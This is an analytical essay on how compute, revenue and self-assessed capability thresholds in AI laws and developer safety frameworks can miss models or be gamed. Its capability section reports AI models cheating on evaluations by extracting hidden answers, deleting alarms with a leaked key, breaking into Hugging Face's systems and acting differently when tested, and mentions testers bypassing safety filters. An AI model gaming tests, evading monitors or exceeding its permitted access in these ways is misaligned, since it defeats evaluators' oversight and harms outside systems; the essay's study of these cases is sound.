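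The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, and that many techniques greatly improve performance without more training compute. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that rules should instead apply to developers, such as those that spend very large amounts on AI research. Anthropic's framework includes a test of this kind, set at $1 billion in research spending.

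Both sides agree that compute is a crude measure, but they disagree about whether regulators have a better way to decide which models to examine. *Training Compute Thresholds* considers compute the best first filter available and treats more efficient methods as ordinary progress rather than circumvention. But a developer can choose an efficient method partly to keep a model below the threshold, so the same choice can be both progress and circumvention.

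The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model is good evidence for Hooker's side. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each token. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, yet V3 was competitive with much better-funded models at its release in December 2024.

V3 also learned from R1, another DeepSeek model. Casper and colleagues point out that the widely quoted $6 million cost of V3 excludes the compute used to train R1. No legal duty depended on that figure, so the omission is an example of narrow accounting rather than evasion.

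Developers have nevertheless kept increasing their training compute four- to fivefold a year, and they would be unlikely to pay for this if it no longer made models better. Compute is still a useful guide to capability among models built with similar methods, but it is less useful for comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 model.

If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026, well below the EU threshold. The Commission interprets "high-impact capabilities" as those of the most advanced models at the time, so under that reading a model that only matches the best of 2023 may no longer need the extra duties. But a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger would miss such a model.

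### How many models will cross the lines?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many models will exceed each compute threshold by the end of 2028. It projects the total compute available for AI, assumes that 30 to 40 percent of it will go to training released models, and divides that share among large and small models using the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90 percent range |
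|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The laws could cover fewer models than these figures suggest, because some developers won't offer their models in Europe and the state laws also depend on revenue. Companies that modify existing models could push the number up. The forecast is also sensitive to how many companies can afford the largest training runs.

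Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, it would capture a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer wouldn't know its duties in advance. If the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and a developer planning to use 6 × 10^25 would be covered. If a rival then finished a run of 10^27, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and the developer would be exempt.

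With a fixed threshold, only developers planning a model near it have much reason to stay below. *Training Compute Thresholds* estimated that renting enough computing power for 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, and for 10^26 about $70 million. If the EU's extra duties cost $2 million, they would add nearly 30 percent to the computing bill of a developer just above the EU's 10^25 threshold. The leading companies train far above that level and couldn't stay below it without falling badly behind, so the EU threshold is more likely to affect smaller developers.

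### Chips built to fit an export limit

The clearest case of an AI company designing a product to fit a compute-related threshold involves chips, not models. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that reached two limits, one on processing speed and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. The second limit was 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the rate at which Nvidia's A100 exchanges data.

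Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. A chip had to reach both limits to be restricted, so Nvidia only needed to bring it below one of them. It later sold the H800, a version of its faster H100 modified in the same way. The slower connections made it harder to train a model on thousands of chips at once, but engineers could partly work around this, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

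In October 2023 the government replaced the limit on data exchange with a rule based on total processing performance and performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a total processing performance score of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which chips of its density needed a license.

Nvidia again designed a chip to fall just below the threshold, but this time it had to give up much more processing speed. The H20 had only about 15 percent of the H100's speed. It kept very fast memory, which is valuable for running models after training and didn't count toward the new score. In April 2025 the government required a license for the H20 as well, then allowed sales to resume that summer.

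These chips were legal, and Nvidia sold them openly. The government took a year to change the first rule, and during that year Chinese companies could buy chips with nearly all the capability it had wanted to restrict. The second rule worked better because it measured something Nvidia couldn't reduce without making the chip much slower.

### What would bunching look like among AI models?

Nvidia publishes the specifications of its chips, so anyone can see how close the chips are to a limit. Many AI developers don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two can't show whether a developer stopped at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP or went on to 1.5 × 10^25.

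Official notices won't solve this problem, because a test for bunching also needs accurate figures for models just below the EU threshold, and only developers above it have to send notices. The Commission can ask many developers below the threshold for technical documentation, but those with free, open-source models don't have to keep it.

The small number of models also makes bunching hard to detect. If past trends predict five models just below the threshold, there is about a 7 percent chance of seeing nine or more even without any gaming. Kleven and Waseem could detect bunching in Pakistan because they had tax records for a very large number of people. Kumar and Manning's forecast doesn't help much, because its upper estimate for 10^25 is three times its lower one. They also note that regulation could discourage companies from releasing models above a threshold, which would reduce the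 number above it even if nobody bunched below.

It might work better to look at activities that the compute count leaves out. Chen and colleagues detected expenses relabeled as research in China by checking whether firms' other expenses fell at the threshold. Researchers could check whether developers just below 10^25 rely unusually heavily on distillation or published synthetic data, and whether this began when the EU rules took effect in August 2025. They could also compare developers that sell in Europe with similar ones that don't.

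A developer's training compute can drop suddenly for reasons other than avoiding a threshold. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, judged in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it was getting better results from reinforcement learning and other further training on a smaller model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Trump had already revoked Biden's order and California had not yet enacted SB 53, so OpenAI had no legal reason to stay below 10^26.

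## What does a revenue threshold miss when it looks at last year's sales?

California, New York and Illinois apply their $500 million revenue threshold to the previous calendar year's sales. That figure is a good guide to a company's present size if its sales are steady, but it can be too low by a factor of more than twenty if they grow tenfold a year.

Suppose a developer's annualized revenue, meaning what it would earn in a year at its current pace, rises smoothly from R to 10R over a calendar year. Its revenue for that year is

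R × (10 − 1) / ln 10 ≈ 3.91 × R

where ln 10 is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. If the year's revenue is $499 million, R is about $128 million, and the developer ends the year with annualized revenue of $1.28 billion. But because its total for the year was below $500 million, it stays outside the large-developer duties for the whole of the next year.

| Date | Annualized revenue | Revenue the state laws count | Revenue over the last twelve months |
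|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, second year | $1.28 billion | $499 million | $499 million |
| March 31 | $2.3 billion | $499 million | $887 million |
| June 30 | $4.0 billion | $499 million | $1.6 billion |
| December 31 | $12.8 billion | $499 million | $5.0 billion |
| January 1, third year | $12.8 billion | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion |

A quarterly test of the last twelve months' revenue would catch this developer at the end of March, when its annualized revenue is about $2.3 billion. In practice it would take a little longer, because companies need several weeks to close their books. Each month of delay adds another 21 percent to the developer's annualized revenue.

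The lag matters much less at ordinary rates of growth. If the developer's sales only doubled each year, it would end the first year with annualized revenue of about $690 million and the exempt year with about $1.4 billion.

### Has any company grown this fast?

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4,585 million in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* (2026). Its revenue was 9.4 times the previous year's in 2024 and 11.9 times in 2025.

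If SB 53 had been in force a year earlier, Anthropic's 2024 revenue would have exempted it from the large-developer duties throughout 2025. Its annualized revenue was near $1 billion in December 2024 and reached $3 billion by May 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI?* (2025). On February 12, 2026, six weeks after the exemption would have ended, Anthropic put the figure at $14 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. The exemption might have made little practical difference, because Anthropic already published its own safety policy.

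A test applied each quarter to the previous twelve months' revenue would have covered Anthropic at the end of March 2025. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) gives revenue of $1,163 million for the first half of 2025 and $787 million for the second quarter, which leaves $376 million for the first quarter. If sales had been flat during 2024, revenue for the twelve months to March 2025 would have been about $665 million. Sales were growing, so the actual total was higher.

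The lag did not exempt any of the best-known American developers from the California law. Anthropic's revenue was far above the $500 million threshold when the law took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024. Google and Meta had passed the threshold long before they trained large language models. The lag will matter for the next company that grows as fast as Anthropic did.

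### The case for annual revenue

A revenue test spares small companies, and at $500 million even duties costing $2 million a year would take only 0.4 percent of revenue.

Annual revenue is also comparatively reliable. A company that has raised hundreds of millions of dollars usually has audited annual accounts, although SB 53 does not require the revenue figure to come from them. Annualized revenue would be more up to date, but each company calculates it differently. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* describes private companies' methods as so opaque that rivals can easily attack the results.

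A twelve-month total updated each quarter would be a compromise, but its newest quarter would often be unaudited, and it would still lag behind a fast-growing company's current sales. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had revenue of $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, including $16.8 billion in the last three. At that quarter's rate, its annual revenue would be about $67 billion, nearly twice the twelve-month total.

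### Large models before large sales

A developer may also train a dangerous model before it sells anything, and then no revenue test will catch the developer, however often officials apply the test. Spending can far exceed sales, as Anthropic's did in 2024, when it had an operating loss of $2.98 billion on revenue of $386 million. Its operating costs were therefore about $3.4 billion.

A training run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $70 million in 2024. A startup that can raise that much can probably afford to write a risk plan, even if it has no customers.

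Because of the exemption, California doesn't receive such a startup's summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), called these summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release. A laboratory with no sales is more likely than most to have a powerful model that only its own staff use.

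Such a laboratory doesn't have to publish the short report either, until it makes the model available to someone outside the company. Until then, its main duties are to report critical safety incidents and respect whistleblower protections. The state may not learn about the model unless something goes wrong or an employee speaks up.

### How far does the affiliate clause reach?

The affiliate clause covers some laboratories without sales. SB 53 uses "affiliate" in its usual legal sense, meaning a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. If a retailer with sales of $10 billion owns a laboratory outright, the laboratory becomes a large developer as soon as it starts a big enough training run.

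Amazon is an investor in Anthropic but doesn't look like an affiliate. It has put about $18 billion into the company and has an economic stake of roughly 9 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. Just before Anthropic's public offering, its founders' company will receive 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

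Amazon also lends to Anthropic, supplies it with computers and sells its models, but these ties seem a weak argument that it has control without votes, especially as Google and Microsoft have similar ones. Whether Amazon controls Anthropic no longer matters, because Anthropic's own revenue is far above the threshold. Under the same rule in 2025, whether Anthropic had the heavier duties would have depended on the answer.

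Joint ventures are harder to classify. Suppose two companies, each with $400 million in sales, are equal owners of a laboratory that sells nothing. If both count as controlling it, their combined $800 million makes it a large developer, but if neither does, its revenue is zero.

SB 53 does not limit the revenue it counts to American sales, so a foreign parent's worldwide revenue presumably counts. California would have trouble checking the accounts of a private parent company abroad, and the exchange rate could decide a close case. A group with revenue of €450 million is above the threshold at $1.15 to the euro and below it at $1.10.

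If a government owns both a laboratory and an oil company, the clause could count the oil company's sales toward the laboratory's revenue, because the two arguably have the same controlling owner. If the government only gives the laboratory grants or free computing, it may not control the laboratory, and there may be no sales to add. No court has yet had to settle these questions.

### Gross or net?

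Even a developer's own revenue depends on how it accounts for sales through cloud providers such as Amazon, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service and the cloud provider keeps $16. The developer makes the same profit whether it books the sale gross, with revenue of $100 and an expense of $16, or net, with revenue of $84.

Anthropic records sales through partners as gross revenue, while OpenAI records some of its sales through partners such as Microsoft as net revenue, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Under accounting rules, the choice depends largely on whether the developer controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the service. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different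 conclusions.

OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, took a harsher view in an April 2026 memo to staff, calling Anthropic's annualized revenue "inflated", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). She put the excess at roughly $8 billion out of $30 billion, or 27 percent. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances later told Axios that switching to net booking would lower the company's revenue by only 6 to 10 percent.

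Anthropic's accounts provide a rough check on the two claims. In 2025 it paid about $351 million in fees on $2.16 billion of sales through Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Those fees were about 8 percent of its total revenue, which fits the lower estimate. But in the first half of 2026, its fees to cloud providers and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, an increase equal to about 17 percent of its revenue for that half. The effect in early 2026 was therefore probably between the two claims, although net booking might not apply to all of these fees.

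Neither company is near $500 million, but the choice between gross and net could decide whether a smaller developer has the heavier duties. A developer with $530 million in sales, including $250 million through cloud providers that keep 16 percent, would have revenue of $530 million if it books gross and $490 million if it books net. SB 53 refers to "annual gross revenues", which a regulator might read as the full price that customers pay. In ordinary use, though, gross revenue means revenue before expenses, and a company that books net doesn't count the provider's share as revenue at all.

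How a fast-growing company books its revenue matters less than the lag in the test. If net booking lowers revenue by 17 percent, it keeps a developer under the threshold only when gross revenue is between $500 million and about $600 million. If a developer is growing tenfold a year, its twelve-month total passes through that range in about a month. But under a calendar-year test, a developer in that range on December 31 avoids the rule for a full year.

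### Counting research spending as well

Anthropic's June framework (2026) would cover a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even if its AI revenue is below $500 million. The framework sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the state laws.

The spending test would close much of the gap for well-funded laboratories without sales. If it used the previous year's figures, it would also have covered Anthropic in 2025, a year before the revenue test did. Anthropic's costs in 2024 were $3.4 billion, so its research spending would have been below $1 billion only if about 70 percent of those costs had gone to other things, which is unlikely for a company with so few sales.

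But the $1 billion threshold is high enough to exempt a laboratory with no sales and a research budget of $600 million, which could pay for several training runs of 10^26 operations at the 2024 price. Anthropic also has an interest in the design, since it is far above both thresholds and the spending test would extend its duties to competitors that have raised a lot of money but sold little.

The test also requires deciding what counts as AI research, which the framework does not define. Developers use the same computers to train models and to answer customers' requests. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, but a total like this doesn't show how much went to research.

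Suppose a developer spends $1.4 billion on computing and $150 million on researchers' salaries. If it assigns 60 percent of the computing to research, its research spending is $990 million and the developer is exempt. If it assigns 65 percent, its research spending is $1.06 billion and the developer is covered. It might also lower the figure by describing engineers who improve a model as product staff, or by spreading the cost of new chips over more years.

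The Chinese tax cut led companies to relabel office costs as research, but some AI developers would have a reason to do the opposite and relabel research as something else. American companies that claim a tax credit for research have an incentive to report more of it. But the tax definition of research need not match the one in an AI law, so a company might be able to report a high figure for the tax credit and a low figure under the AI law.

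### Gaps and gaming so far

A developer would be gaming the rule if, for example, it delayed sales to stay below the threshold. A developer that earns $499 million because that is all it sold is not gaming the rule, and neither is a startup that spends its first two years on research. The legislature chose a test that leaves them out.

Such a delay is unusually easy for a fast-growing developer. If its sales are growing tenfold a year and on course to reach $503 million, it takes in about $3.5 million a day by late December. It can stay at $500 million by moving less than one day's sales into January, and so avoid the heavier duties for a year. If the test were applied every quarter to the previous twelve months' sales, the same move would put off those duties for only three months.

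Developers also have a strong reason to report high revenue, because investors value them partly by their sales. Anthropic is seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion, about 57 times its revenue for the twelve months to September 2026. A startup hoping for even a fraction of that multiple wouldn't want to reduce its reported revenue by much. But that probably wouldn't stop it from delaying one day's sales, since it could easily explain the delay to investors.

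There is no well-documented case of an AI developer holding down its revenue to avoid these laws. The dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic was about whether a company had overstated its sales. It is also early to expect such a case, because developers had only three months after California enacted SB 53 to influence their 2025 revenue. Their 2026 revenue is the first full-year figure they could plan around, and it will determine which of them have the heavier duties in 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws also take effect.

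## How reliable are capability thresholds that developers assess themselves?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards. Developers calculate their revenue under shared accounting rules, which leave some room for choice, but no shared rule exists for measuring how dangerous a model is, so they have written their own. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety policy but lets them set the thresholds.

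OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical level for three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for similar abilities. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and relies on early-warning tests to show when a model is nearing one.

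At all three companies, the developer defines the level, chooses the tests, runs them, judges the result and can amend the policy. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leadership reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's sales, then decides whether the model needs more safety work before release, or delegates that decision. Either can decide without the group's advice, but the board can reverse the decision. Amendments to the framework follow the same route.

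### From definition to decision

The first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. A model reaches that level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

OpenAI would have to attack real companies to test directly whether a model can carry out a severely harmful attack. Instead, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company studied past attacks that did severe harm, concluded that each had required three skills, and chose a test for each skill.

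| Skill | Test | How OpenAI scored it | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional-level hacking puzzles | Chance of at least one success in 12 attempts | About the same as its successor | About the same as its predecessor |
| Consistency | 34 flawed web applications | Average success on a single attempt, over three attempts | 87% | 90% |
| Complete attacks | 15 simulated networks | At least one success in 16 attempts | 53% | 80% |

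OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex not consistent enough for High. The gap between the two models was about three attempts out of 102 on the consistency test. It was much larger on the simulated networks, where one model solved 12 and the other solved 8.

The scoring rule for the networks was lenient. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has an 81 percent chance of at least one success in sixteen, so it would probably pass. If OpenAI had required success in most attempts, it would almost certainly fail. The lenient rule makes sense for a safety test because an attacker can also try sixteen times.

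OpenAI had to decide whether to count some results. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the alarms and completed the attack. OpenAI removed the key, ran the scenario again and recorded a failure. Counting the first result would have raised the score from 80 to 87 percent.

An outside firm, Irregular, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a different test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI also considered its own three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It therefore said only that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached High, and treated it as High as a precaution.

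OpenAI then had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. Testers had spent 1,375 hours trying to get past one of its filters and found six methods that worked on every sample request. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI still found the safeguards sufficient, partly because it would monitor users and ban those who abused the model. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no number for what is sufficient.

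### One model, three estimates

In June, METR, an organization that tests AI models, had a harder problem scoring another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

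Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure and 70 percent if it counts as success. If the tester discards the four attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50 percent. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied far more than this:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
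|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If a safety policy set a threshold at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. The usual rule also puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports.

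Counting cheating as failure is reasonable, since the model didn't do the task. But a model that breaks into the testing software has shown a skill that matters for security. Discarding the attempts avoids having to decide how to score them, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR reported that it had changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

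### Has AI doubled the speed of research?

Thresholds for automated AI research depend even more on judgment. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is at the Critical level if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. This makes 2024 a base period, and somebody has to decide which later models are a generation apart. OpenAI calls the measure a lagging indicator, since research would have run at five times the 2024 speed for months before a model met it. The framework therefore has an alternative test, which is whether the model is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". This test doesn't require waiting, but it is harder to define.

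Anthropic's test depends on whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of research speed. Suppose a developer's models used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale and now improve by 20, but the developer has also hired more researchers and bought more chips. If the models would still have improved by only 10 points without AI, then AI has doubled the speed and the developer has crossed the threshold. If they would have improved by 14 points, AI has raised the speed by only 43 percent. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so the developer has to estimate it.

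Anthropic has also estimated that its Claude models "lead" 26 percent of its AI development work, a figure discussed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks. If the rating model mistook one in ten human-led tasks for AI-led ones and made no other errors, a true share of 18 percent would appear as 26. The opposite error would make the AI-led share look too low. Having both people and models rate a sample of tasks would show which error is more common.

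### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

When OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, it applied safeguards against misuse by customers. Its framework also requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability. Misalignment means that the model itself acts against its developer's wishes, for example by sabotaging research.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so had broken California's SB 53. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It considered the safeguards necessary only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

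The framework's table lists the risk in one column and the required safeguards in another. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the risk column, and the safeguards column has no such condition. OpenAI's reading is possible because a safeguard exists to deal with a risk, but the Midas Project's is more natural. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

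OpenAI conceded in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any High cyber model needs the safeguards. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. But it published this explanation with the model, and by then the stricter reading would already have required the safeguards. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

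An appendix to the framework might have let OpenAI satisfy even the stricter reading. A developer can show that it is protected against a misaligned model by showing that the model can't act autonomously. This requires good tests of long-range autonomy, but OpenAI admitted that it had none and was relying on proxies. It also admitted that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only afterward, would be inadequate for a formal report on those risks.

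The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI said its proxy tests and its Safety Advisory Group supported its view. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's system card described the simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", although improved autonomy may still fall short of the ability described in the framework.

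OpenAI therefore handled two uncertainties in opposite ways. It couldn't rule out High cyber capability, so it applied the safeguards against misuse. It couldn't measure long-range autonomy well either, but it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards against misalignment.

In February 2026, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A court would have to decide how much weight to give a developer's explanation of its own policy. If courts usually accept the developer's explanation, SB 53 will give companies a reason to write vague policies, because vague wording will protect them better than precise wording.

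### Commitments that gave way

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced that policy with a version that dropped this commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise it would fall behind and safety would suffer. The company turned some of its former requirements into recommendations for the whole industry.

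Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing protections. It also introduced regular Risk Reports, which assess its overall risk, and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals. The new policy may therefore give outsiders more information about current risks but less assurance about what Anthropic will do if the risks grow.

The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But the writer accepted that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that many close observers considered the change a broken commitment.

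The warning weakens the charge of bad faith, but it also made the old commitment less useful. A pause puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage when competitors are close behind and haven't promised to stop, and Anthropic had reserved the right to change its mind under those conditions. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can relax its own, provided it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival.

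Anthropic has continued to amend its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July 8, less than five months after the rewrite. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Early definitions often turn out to be poor, and an amendment can make a rule stricter, so frequent changes don't show that a company is easing its rules. In March, for example, Anthropic described new ways for employees to report possible violations. But a result from February and one from August may not be comparable if the threshold changed in between.

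Companies can also split their promises between documents. Calvin criticized Anthropic for writing a separate compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal use. OpenAI has its own *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulatory purposes. A separate document can help a company meet different legal requirements, but it may also let it keep its more ambitious promises out of the text that a regulator enforces.

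The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* claims that companies consistently set aside commitments that conflict with a launch. The group looks for violations, so its list is useful for finding cases but can't show how often violations occur. Estimating that would also require counting the launches at which a company met an inconvenient commitment.

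### Ratings that cost the developer money

In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity but predicted that its models would cross the threshold soon. Less than three months later, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, although the evidence was uncertain. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it also counts a refusal to answer as a success, so that refusals don't hide the model's abilities.

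The High rating made the product less convenient because OpenAI sent some risky requests to a less capable model and required frequent users of advanced hacking functions to prove their identity. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24 percent of the answers its monitor flagged belonged to the categories it was meant to detect. Many legitimate users of these functions would therefore have faced these controls.

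OpenAI went further with its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cyber capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

By then, OpenAI was also dealing with a July incident in which agents in one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned run. It estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If running those models costs $500 million a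 year, the monitoring costs another $100 million.

On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the computer it ran on. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate security work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating and sold it only to vetted customers.

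In late November, Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the same announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

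These decisions are hard to explain if developers choose the rating that burdens them least. Other motives may have contributed, since a low rating for a stronger model would have been hard to defend after the Hugging Face incident, and a Critical rating is also a sign to security firms that the product is powerful. But a company that only wanted publicity could have praised Astra's abilities without delaying its training.

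OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after the model was declared Critical. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some of the work in August and continued the rest under stricter controls, then judged that the safeguards it had built were sufficient. Those controls may well have been good enough, but OpenAI was still working out the standard while preparing the model for release.

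A developer can thus rate its model honestly and still be too lenient about the safeguards. The ratings for GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra were cautious, but the judgments about what safeguards those ratings required were more doubtful.

### Between one assessment and the next

OpenAI promises to review its framework at least once a year. In cybersecurity, its models went from below the High threshold in November 2025 to Critical in September 2026, ten months later. Both crossings could have happened between yearly reviews, though the company can update the framework sooner.

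Developers also use models internally before they publish a report on them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. This is a good reason to start with limited use, but it also means that passing the tests had not ensured that the model was safe to use, even inside the company.

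After the Hugging Face incident, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that an internal OpenAI model appeared to have already reached the Critical level. In its August announcement, OpenAI rated all the earlier models it had assessed for advanced cyber capabilities as High. A model can qualify as Critical in two ways. One is to find flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which a single successful attack doesn't prove it can do. The other is to devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Whether the model met this second criterion depends on whether Hugging Face counts as a hardened target and the attack as novel.

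Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, and left out some other training and testing in which models could use tools. It has since extended monitoring to all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

California's quarterly summaries of internal risks reduce but don't eliminate the delay before officials learn about those risks. If a developer sends a summary on January 1 and starts using a new model the next day, the state may not receive the developer's assessment of that model until April. By then, the model could have spent three months writing code for its successor.

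## Which ways of checking and designing thresholds reduce gaming?

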